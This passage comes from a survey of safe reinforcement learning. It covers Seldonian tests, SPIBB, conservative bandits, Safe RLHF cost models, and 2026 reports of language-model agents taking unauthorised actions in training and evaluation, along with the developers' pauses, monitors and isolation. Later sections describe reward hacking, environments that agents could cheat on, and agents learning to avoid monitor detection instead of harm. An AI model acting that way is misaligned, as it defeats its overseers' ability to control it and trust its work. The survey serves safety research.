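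These error rates come from a version that repeats the process, using each accepted policy to collect more data. Repetition weakens the guarantee. The original paper put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The version in the experiments also reuses old test data that had already influenced which policies it ran, so even with the capped bound, its guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small.

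### Seldonian algorithms

A policy can earn more than its predecessor and still do more harm. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science*, extended the approach to any harm that the user can measure. They call the algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a solution behaves undesirably, and a limit δ. The designer must then build an algorithm a for which

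Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns. The user does not need to know g for any particular solution. It is enough to be able to recognise the harm in the data, for example by marking each day on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low.

As in the 2015 work, the algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the data, tests it on the rest, and may return "no solution found". Algorithms that rely on approximations such as the t-test are called "quasi-Seldonian".

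In the first experiment, the team predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian methods kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In the second experiment, the team predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 and tried five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials for each. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed at least one.

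The third experiment used a simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the old one did. In 200 trials the algorithm never broke this constraint, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke the constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar, because it picked whichever policy looked best in noisy data.

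The guarantee counts every run, including those that return no solution. If an algorithm returns a solution in only one run in ten, half of those solutions could be harmful without breaking a 5% limit. A user who receives a solution may therefore have less reason for confidence than "95%" suggests.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) introduced SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, an algorithm that determines separately for each action in each state whether the new policy may differ from the old one. It counts how often the action was taken in that state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes the action there with the same probability as the old one.

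Suppose the old policy chooses three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain 40, 25 and 2 examples of these actions, respectively. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB leaves the third action's probability at 0.2. It gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the first two actions has the higher estimated value.

Ordinary learning from records fails when a rare action happened to turn out well once or twice. In a 5 × 5 grid world, Laroche and colleagues collected data and learned a policy from it 100,000 times. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning did better than the old policy on average but fairly often produced a terrible policy. With SPIBB, even the average of the worst 1% of runs matched or beat the old policy's score, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded episodes. High-confidence policy improvement was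 also nearly safe, but Laroche and colleagues had tuned it for performance, which led them to use δ = 0.9, a very weak test if δ has its usual meaning.

SPIBB also has a theorem that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most ζ. If the range of returns stays fixed, ζ grows in proportion to the planning horizon, whereas the amount of data that importance weighting needs can grow exponentially with it. But for the grid world, with a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a ζ above 100, although returns there never exceed 1, so the evidence that small thresholds are safe is experimental. A variant that may also take rarely seen actions *less* often than the old policy has no theorem, but it was usually safer in the tests.

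In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, ordinary learning made the old policy much worse on average. SPIBB improved the policy, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also improved the worst tenth of 300 runs. States in this task vary continuously, so SPIBB had to replace exact counts with a measure of how many similar examples were in the data.

Later work has kept the idea of falling back on the old policy case by case. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) trains a policy that can abstain, in which case the baseline is used instead. The paper reports that the learned policy was worse than the baseline in no more than 5% of over 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) points out that most existing guarantees cover only fixed data sets and small tables of states. It proves similar results for agents that keep learning with neural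 networks, as long as each update stays close to the current policy.

### Saving up for experiments

All of these methods learn from records. A company may instead want to experiment on live customers without losing too much money in the meantime. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm that cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. In their version of the bandit problem, one arm is the familiar default, with an average reward of μ₀. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

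total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

Here α is the share it may lose, 0.1 in this case. The difference between the two sides is the learner's *budget*.

If the default earns 0.5, each round with it adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the learner has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the arm whose error bar has the highest upper end, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. It then calculates the budget using the lower ends of the error bars and plays the default instead if the result is negative. Once the lower end of an arm's error bar exceeds 0.45, playing that arm no longer uses up the budget.

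The constraint holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. It adds regret of about K/(αμ₀) for K untried arms, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Playing the default until it has built up enough surplus reward to cover all future experiments would instead multiply the whole regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. In simulations with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as an unconstrained algorithm.

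A learner that has accumulated much more reward than the constraint requires may still make a very bad choice without violating it. Liaw and Plaut note that work of this type generally assumes that the harm in one step is bounded and that the baseline satisfies the constraint by a known margin. These assumptions are reasonable for website revenue, but they don't help if one action can cause irreparable damage.

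Other papers make the constraint stricter. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the learner actually receives, so low rewards count against the learner even when they are due to chance. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to reach the set share of the baseline's, so the learner can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a later shortfall.

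### Comparing with a treatment the patient did not receive

In a clinical trial, a doctor may want each patient to do about as well as under standard care. But nobody can observe how a patient who gets the new treatment would have done under the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates that missing outcome from earlier records and adds the estimate to SAFE-BOCP, the algorithm that permits a chosen share α of unsafe trials.

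Suppose a model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and that in a separate set of records, 99% of patients had a drop at most 6 points larger than the model predicted. Conformal prediction then puts the upper limit for standard care at 16 points. If the doctor accepts a shortfall of 2 points, the new treatment must lower blood pressure by at least 14. A reduction of 13 counts as a violation, even though the standard drug would probably have achieved only about 10.

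The upper limit is too low for up to a fraction ε of patients, so the algorithm uses a stricter target of (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.04. Four separate estimates of this kind would reduce the target to about 0.01.

In tests on a chemical-reaction simulator and on film ratings, the algorithm kept violations below the permitted share, and most of the counted violations were not real. When the permitted shortfall was small, the algorithm often fell back on the standard choice. Avery and colleagues say that limiting the share of violations is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

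### Harmful baselines and changing conditions

As with other forms of baseline safety, an insulin policy that often causes low blood sugar could pass the Seldonian test if its predecessor was equally dangerous. The user can make the test stricter by raising the required performance or by defining g with an absolute limit. Fewer candidates will then pass, and when none does, the old policy usually stays in use. These tests therefore protect against a bad change but not against the harm the old policy continues to cause while the algorithm waits for more data. SPIBB has a similar weakness. When Laroche and colleagues gave it a bad baseline and little data, it was too cautious, and ordinary learning did better on average and in the worst runs.

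Like the cost in constrained reinforcement learning, g covers only the harms that the user has thought of, as the 2019 paper acknowledges.

The guarantees also assume that the future resembles the data. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and mentioned that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. More data from the same period would not help, because a bound calculated from a million summer visits can be very tight and still be wrong for December.

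Avery and colleagues allow for some kinds of change. If the records come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, their method gives more weight to the records of older patients. If conditions change over time, it chooses standard care at every other step to keep its records current. But the weights have to be right, and they can correct only for measured differences.

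## Safe RLHF (2023) and the training of language-model agents

Sensors can easily record a collision or a drop in blood sugar as a cost, but no sensor detects dangerous advice, so a developer who wants to limit harm in text must first train a program to recognise it.

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. When there is only one score, a person choosing between a refusal and a full answer to a dangerous question has to decide how much harm to accept for a more useful response.

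In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this judgement in two and treated harm as a constraint. They describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

### A reward model and a cost model

Crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed more often when they ranked the two separately than when they gave a single overall preference, but they still disagreed roughly a third of the time.

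The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It assumes that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))))

so a response that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons.

The *cost model* C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, except that the more harmful response gets the higher score. Training also pushes C above zero for responses marked unsafe and below zero for those marked safe, so zero is the border between the two. A score of 2 means an estimated 88% chance that a person would mark the response unsafe. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

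### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues start from a strict objective:

maximise E[ R(y, x) ] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y

This is stepwise safety, with each response as one step. They note that it is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and replace it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[ R(y, x) ] subject to E[ C(y, x) ] + d ≤ 0

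Here E averages over the training prompts and the language model's responses to them, and d is a safety margin rather than the limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight on cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian. *BeaverTails* (2023) had also applied PPO-Lagrangian to a language model.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the rule for updating λ:

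ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J_C

J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, estimated from a moving average of the cost model's scores. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, λ rises to 1.22 if the average cost is 2 above the limit and falls to 0.82 if it is 2 below. Because the rule updates the logarithm of λ, λ never reaches zero.

Switching to an average weakens the constraint more here than it would in Safety Gym, where costs cannot be negative. The cost model can give negative scores, so very mild responses can offset harmful ones even when the limit is zero. If ninety responses score −2 and ten score 5, the average is −1.3, which is well within the limit even though the cost model rates ten of the responses as harmful. The average also depends on the prompts, because adding harmless questions lowers it without changing how the language model answers dangerous ones.

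### The results in 2023

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model by today's standards that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts. They trained it in three rounds, each time collecting new responses and judgements, training new reward and cost models, and then training the language model. From the second round on, researchers also looked for prompts that made the current model misbehave and added them to the training set.

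Human judges found 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Based on human judgments, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. A model that had only learned to refuse would not have gained so much in helpfulness.

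The team also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the middle ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

These results show that a method from robotics could work on a language model. They are weaker evidence of how safe the method would make a current model, because Alpaca-7B left so much room for improvement and the test prompts came from the method's developers.

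### A limit on a learned cost

The constraint requires the cost model's average score over a set of prompts to be below the limit. But in the second and third rounds, the cost model misclassified the safety of a response in about one test case in seven. That error rate is several times the final model's 2.45% rate of harmful responses, so the case for the final model's safety depends on the human checks and not on the constraint.

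Training may make the cost model's mistakes matter more, because it favours responses with low predicted costs, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly rates as safe. This is a form of reward hacking, one of the problems described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Collecting new judgements in every round should help, since people can correct mistakes that the language model has begun to exploit. Dai and colleagues also recommend additional checks before and after the model responds, and note that their method covers only single exchanges.

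The constraint does not limit harm during training, when λ may still be too low. This is usually a small problem for a chatbot, because its responses go to scoring programs and to crowdworkers, who may find them unpleasant to read, but nobody acts on them.

### Successors and high-confidence tests

Later methods enforce the limit differently or apply it to something else. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors, including SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025), which turns the constrained problem into supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

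HC-RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues (2025), replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, using the Seldonian framework that Thomas and colleagues had applied to predicting grades and setting insulin doses. A simple test might clip every cost score to between −5 and 5 and measure the trained model's average cost on 2,000 fresh prompts. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.27, so the measured average would have to be below −0.27 to meet a limit of zero.

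Such a test protects against a lucky sample of prompts. If the cost model supplies the scores, the test cannot detect the cost model's mistakes, and a larger sample would only give a more precise average of the wrong scores. The test also covers only prompts like those in the sample.

RAD, a 2026 method also by Chittepu and colleagues, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Its constraint is a form of *dominance*, which usually means that the share of responses above any given cost must be no larger than in a reference distribution. Under such a constraint, mild responses could no longer offset harmful ones.

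### Agents that act while they learn

A language-model *agent* can run commands, edit files and use websites. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on a large collection of tasks, called *environments*, each with its own tools and a way of scoring the result. The agent attempts each task repeatedly, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so every attempt is a form of exploration. A tool call takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, and a penalty at the end of the attempt comes too late to prevent any harm the call causes.

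In 2026, developers reported unauthorised actions by agents in training and evaluation, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute, a British government body, plans to help establish good practice but not to impose requirements.

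### Pauses and safety cases

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity behind an alert about a serious security violation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

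Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. The incidents that prompted the decision had happened in evaluations, not in training. Anthropic built a classifier for evaluations and a similar one for training. The evaluation classifier can block a suspicious tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading AI laboratory to disclose a pause of this kind.

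Earlier in the year, in February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and tasks that an agent could cheat on.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to see what such faults can do. In simulated tests, this training made the model more likely to take harmful actions to complete a task. Because the experiment used only faulty environments, it shows that they can cause this behaviour, but not how much they contribute when they are a small share of ordinary training. Anthropic does not consider faulty environments the sole cause of the incidents.

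OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

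Under the guidelines, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, test the isolation of their training systems repeatedly, keep records that nobody can alter, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether these measures would be enough, but thought that implementing all of them would be a great improvement.

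OpenAI paused training again in September and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment.

By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders were also proposing shared standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level of capability. The proposal did not specify who would enforce this. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said this was unrelated to any security incident.

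### Do the assumptions of safe exploration hold?

The theorems in earlier sections depend on assumptions such as a known cost signal, a safe starting policy, or a limit on the harm a mistake can cause. The comparison below is an inference from the developers' accounts.

Most constrained reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the designer can measure the cost, apart from random noise. But an agent with many tools can do harm in ways that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a model that existing tests had not captured. A cost based on those tests would have missed them too. Anthropic also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings that had correctly flagged a faulty environment.

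Training an agent on the cost can also make the cost a less reliable measure of harm. If developers penalise whatever a monitor flags, the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of harm. Anthropic modified its training classifier to reduce this incentive, and OpenAI's guidelines would hide an agent's written reasoning from automatic graders. Constrained reinforcement learning trains the agent on the cost, but these developers have a reason to keep some evidence of harm out of training and use it only to stop the agent.

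Algorithms such as DOPE and CSTRL need a starting policy that is known to satisfy the limit. For a language model, that knowledge has to come from testing. In a later post about its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A good starting model may also get worse. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor.

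Even a very low risk of failure per attempt can add up over training. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, a million attempts have a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

Developers can pause the agent inside its isolated computer, which is a fairly safe fallback. They can also restore an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did in February. Restoring old weights recovers the model, but it does not undo a message that the agent has sent or a file that it has deleted elsewhere.

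Developers are trying hardest to satisfy the assumption that an agent's effects are bounded. OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. It keeps its frontier models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models test the barriers. If the isolation holds, an agent can make mistakes without hurting anyone outside, much as a robot can crash in a simulator.

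But testing is weaker evidence than the proof behind a shield. OpenAI's tests revealed previously unknown flaws, which it fixed before resuming training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI warns against relying on isolation alone.

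An agent trained in isolation, without live internet access, may still need that access after release and may then meet situations that its training did not include. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the same drawback in simulators. OpenAI says that alignment and other controls become more important as a model gains wider access, so the evidence for them has to come partly from tests in an environment that differs from the one where the agent will work.

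## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Isolating a language-model agent from the internet and tuning a quadrotor inside a safe set both count as safe learning, but they limit different things at different times. The table compares the main methods. L is the Lipschitz constant, B is the bound on the RKHS norm, and E is the largest measurement error.

| Method | What it constrains | When | Each step or average | Limit or baseline | Known or assumed beforehand | Guarantee |
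|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer | Chance of getting home | During learning | Average over the agent's belief | Limit δ | A reliable belief about the environment | Each plan has at least a δ chance of return, if the belief is right |
| SafeMDP | Safety of each state, and a way back | During learning | Each step | Limit h | Safe starting states, effects of actions, L, B | No unsafe state in the whole run, with high probability |
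| CPO | Expected cost | At each update | Average | Limit d | A cost signal | A bounded excess over d, for an idealised update |
| LB-SGD | Expected cost | During learning | Average | Limit d | A policy below the limit, a bound on curvature | Every policy within the limit, with high probability |
| SafeOpt | Result of each trial | During learning | Each trial | Limit h | Safe settings, L, B | No unsafe trial, with high probability |
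| LoSBO | Result of each trial | During learning | Each trial | Limit h | Safe settings, L, E | No unsafe trial |
| Asking a mentor for help | Total reward | During learning | Total over the run | The mentor | Similar states need similar actions, a simple class of policies | Average shortfall and rate of asking tend to zero |
| S4VM | Correct labels on the given points | Afterwards | Total over the points | Ordinary SVM | One candidate labelling is right | No fewer correct labels |
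| Loog's pessimistic likelihood | Log-likelihood of the training set | Afterwards | Total over the points | Supervised classifier | A model trained by maximum likelihood | Never lower, whatever the true labels |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Expected return | Before each change of policy | Average | Old policy | The old policy's probabilities, stable conditions | A worse policy passes with probability at most δ |
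| Safe RLHF | Predicted harm of responses | By the end of training | Average | Fixed limit | Human judgements of harm | None |

No survey covers all of these cases. Wachi and colleagues survey reinforcement learning under numerical constraints. They mention constraints on returnability, on variance and in formal logic, but leave them out of their theory. They do not cover policy improvement over a baseline or semi-supervised learning. Kim and colleagues review 18 algorithms, including SafeOpt, SafeMDP and several from evolutionary computing, but not CPO or any method that compares its result with a baseline.

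Wachi and colleagues also record which algorithms have a safety guarantee. They list none for CPO during or after training, presumably because they don't count a theorem that allows some excess over the limit.

### Each step and on average

If the cost at every step is at most ξ, the mean cost per step is also at most ξ. The converse is false, because a policy with a cost of 0 on nine steps and 1 on the tenth has a mean cost of 0.1 but breaks any per-step limit below 1.

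Even the first implication weakens when the stepwise guarantee holds only with high probability. Suppose a run contains violations with probability δ, and a single step can cost up to c_max. The expected cost per step is then at most

(1 − δ)·ξ + δ·c_max

With ξ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and c_max = 10, this is 0.595, almost six times the stepwise limit. An algorithm can therefore keep every step within the limit with high probability and still exceed the same limit on average, if its rare failures are severe enough.

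Wachi and colleagues work out how seven common constraints relate to one another. A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is a limit on expected cost, with a cost of 1 per visit. A limit on the *probability* of ever entering an unsafe state is harder to handle, but it can be replaced with the same limit on expected visits. The replacement is stricter, because the probability of at least one visit is never more than the expected number of visits. The drone in the first section had a 0.1 probability of hitting a wall on any one flight, but its expected number of hits was 0.5. It would therefore meet a limit of 0.2 on the probability of a hit but fail the same limit on expected hits.

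The other main reduction also uses the remaining budget, as in the first section, but in expectation. A policy keeps its expected total cost within the limit exactly when, at every step, its expected cost is no more than its expected remaining budget. An average limit is therefore a special case of a limit at each step, but it does not guarantee stepwise safety, because both quantities are averages over many episodes.

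The thresholds in this reduction also depend on the policy, so nobody can set them in advance. With a budget of 1 and no discounting, a policy that uses 0.8 on the first step has 0.2 left for the second, while a policy that uses 0.1 has 0.9 left. The reduction is more useful when the total must stay within the limit with certainty, because the agent can then track its remaining budget as it acts.

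Baseline safety fits this scheme only partly. One can define cost as the reward lost compared with the old policy and set the limit to zero. The old policy then meets the limit exactly, so a conservative bandit needs a permitted loss α before it can experiment. But this cost is negative whenever the new policy does better, and the budget argument requires costs that are never negative. With negative costs, a learner could go far over budget and recover by the end of the run. The constraint on conservative bandits prevents this because it applies after every round.

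Recoverability is harder to express as an ordinary constraint on states. With a complete model, an engineer could work out which states have no way back and forbid them. But Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer has no such model, and its estimate of the chance of getting back changes as it learns.

### Exploration without travel, and learning without trials

Safe Bayesian optimisation is safe exploration in which the agent does not have to travel between states. If SafeMDP's rover could jump from any state to any other in one step, it could always reach a certified state and return, so the only remaining test would be SafeOpt's rule for certifying a setting from its neighbours.

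Kim and colleagues list four algorithms for agents that do have to travel. SafeMDP and one of its successors require the next state to be one step away, while GoOSE plans several steps ahead. The fourth, a 2019 algorithm called SEOFUR, is for agents that may not know where untried actions lead. It uses a Lipschitz constant to work out which states an action might lead to, and allows the action only if all of them are already known to be safe.

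Whether a problem involves moving through intermediate settings depends on the machine, not on the software. If a valve has to turn through every position between two settings, it may pass through an unsafe range. SafeOpt could certify both settings as safe and still cause an accident as the valve moves between them.

Semi-supervised learning involves no dangerous trials, so it has little in common with SafeOpt beyond pessimism. It is closer to safe policy improvement, which also learns from existing records and compares the result with something already in use. Both fit the pattern

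max over y of min over w in W of [ score(y, w) − score(y₀, w) ]

where y₀ is the baseline, y is a possible replacement, and W contains the possibilities that the method takes seriously. For S4VM, these are the candidate labellings. For Loog's method, they are all possible soft labellings. For policy improvement, they are the environments compatible with the records at the chosen level of confidence. (High-confidence policy improvement tests a single candidate instead of solving this problem directly.) As with S4VM, keeping y₀ always scores zero.

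Policy improvement can become less cautious as data accumulates, because records of past decisions include their outcomes, so more records rule out more environments. In semi-supervised learning, unlabelled points rule out no labellings by themselves, and each new point increases the number of possible labellings. With two classes, ten points have 1,024 possible labellings and twenty have more than a million. A semi-supervised learner therefore needs an assumption about the labels or a loss function with the right shape to become less cautious.

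### A trusted start, regularity and pessimism

Most of the methods with a guarantee start from something known to be acceptable, assume some regularity that connects the known to the unknown, and are pessimistic about whatever is still uncertain.

Without a trusted starting point, there is no basis for judging whether the first trial is safe. Kim and colleagues tabulate 16 algorithms or groups of algorithms, of which 12 need a setting or state known to be safe. The other four tolerate some failures. One of them, violation avoidance (2009), predicts that a new setting will turn out like the nearest one already tested, so it cannot predict a failure until it has had one. Without a trusted starting point, LB-SGD could not guarantee that its first episode would be safe, S4VM would lose the option that scores zero against every candidate, and policy improvement would have no trusted policy to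 fall back on.

Without regularity, SafeOpt can never leave its seed set. Policy improvement relies on conditions staying the same, and S4VM relies on a gap between the categories. An agent with a mentor needs both local generalisation and a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that local generalisation alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

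Pessimism is the easiest ingredient to remove in an experiment. Without it, Moldovan and Abbeel's rover did as badly as an unconstrained one, Vignola and colleagues' method exceeded the cost limit, and the best-looking S4VM candidate sometimes did worse than the ordinary SVM. CPO leaves out the pessimistic bound that its theory contains, which is probably part of why it exceeded its limits in Safety Gym.

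Some methods don't need all of these ingredients. Loog's guarantee requires no assumption about the labels because it holds whatever they are. SAFE-BOCP needs safe settings to retreat to but doesn't assume smoothness, and in exchange it allows a share of trials to be unsafe. Lagrangian methods can start anywhere and assume little, but they react only after the cost has exceeded the limit.

Shields rely on a model that covers everything the real system might do, instead of assuming regularity. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three strengths of guarantee, and class CPO as a soft-constraint method, SafeMDP as one with probabilistic guarantees, and shields as methods with hard guarantees. They consider soft constraints useful where unsafe actions do no major damage, since the agent can then learn about safety from experience, without a model. Probabilistic methods suit systems whose errors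 and disturbances have no firm upper limit.

Many theorems about expected cost also rely on resets. *Avoiding Catastrophe* describes two algorithms that guarantee the agent satisfies constraints it does not know at first. Both need a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin, observed costs, and an environment that periodically returns the agent to the start. DOPE also learns in separate episodes. If every episode starts afresh, no mistake can trap the agent permanently, so these theorems do not address recoverability.

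Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways around the "Heaven or Hell" problem into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help. Resets make errors recoverable, and a safe seed set is a form of prior knowledge. With help from a mentor, their regret bound grows at the same rate as Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for environments where every error is recoverable. A mentor may therefore be able to replace recoverability without slowing learning much, although Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor rather than the best possible policy.

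### Who decides what counts as harm?

Nearly every method in the table starts with a cost, threshold or baseline that someone has supplied, whereas Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 for agents that could avoid catastrophes their designers had not listed.

The dangers that researchers use in experiments are also mostly easy to list. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified 178 risks in 72 papers from 2017 to 2022, such as falling into a hole or losing money on a share. Of these, 148 mainly threatened the agent itself and only ten mainly threatened people or other agents. For 143 of the risks, they could estimate how likely the bad outcome was when the agent took an action that could cause it. The probability was 100% for 112 of these risks and at least 1% for the rest. These figures show that the literature has paid little attention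 to rare harms and to harms to others. They cannot show how many researchers let the agent work out the danger for itself, because the paper defines a risk as something specified from outside.

There is a good case for leaving the definition of harm to people. What counts as an acceptable risk is a decision for patients, doctors and operators, and data alone cannot settle it. A doctor can set a limit on low blood sugar without understanding the algorithm, and an engineer can use the same algorithm for another harm. Beuret (2025), writing about surgical robots, argues that a separate constraint also lets people audit safety apart from performance and adjust the trade-off openly. (Beuret adds that if the cost has no meaningful units, the limit is "just a number" and still needs tuning.)

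The objection is that, for a power grid or a language-model agent, recognising the harm may be most of the difficulty. A theorem about a given cost assumes that somebody has already done this. Optimisation can also make an omission worse, because it favours behaviour that exploits whatever the cost leaves out. Beuret describes surgical tasks in which agents outscored humans with unintuitive manoeuvres that clinicians did not trust. According to Krasowski and colleagues, safety requirements are especially hard to convey through human feedback if they are conditional or rarely apply, and the worst accidents often involve such requirements.

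Each argument is right about a different kind of problem. An insulin pump can cause a few known harms that instruments can measure, so little is lost by taking them as given. But the 2016 request was specifically about agents with too many possible failures to list, and the objection is stronger for those agents.

Two methods in the table come closer to the request. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent avoids anything that would stop it from returning to its starting point, so nobody has to list the states where it could get stuck. This does not cover harms that still let the agent return, such as breaking a vase.

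The other is asking for help, as in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Its agent never observes how dangerous its actions are, so its choices do not depend on what the danger is, and the same guarantee holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Nobody has to write a cost function, but the mentor has to know what to avoid. The agent can also recognise only unfamiliarity, not danger. For example, an agent that had never seen a tiger or a book about tigers would ask its mentor before buying either.

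### Learning the constraint from people

People often follow safety rules they could not write down. The safe distance between cars merging on a motorway, for example, depends on speed, traffic and weather. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from the behaviour of experts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an agent crossing a grid. The agent first plans the shortest route. If the experts went another way, it infers that the part of its route they avoided is forbidden, and plans again. It repeats this until its route matches theirs.

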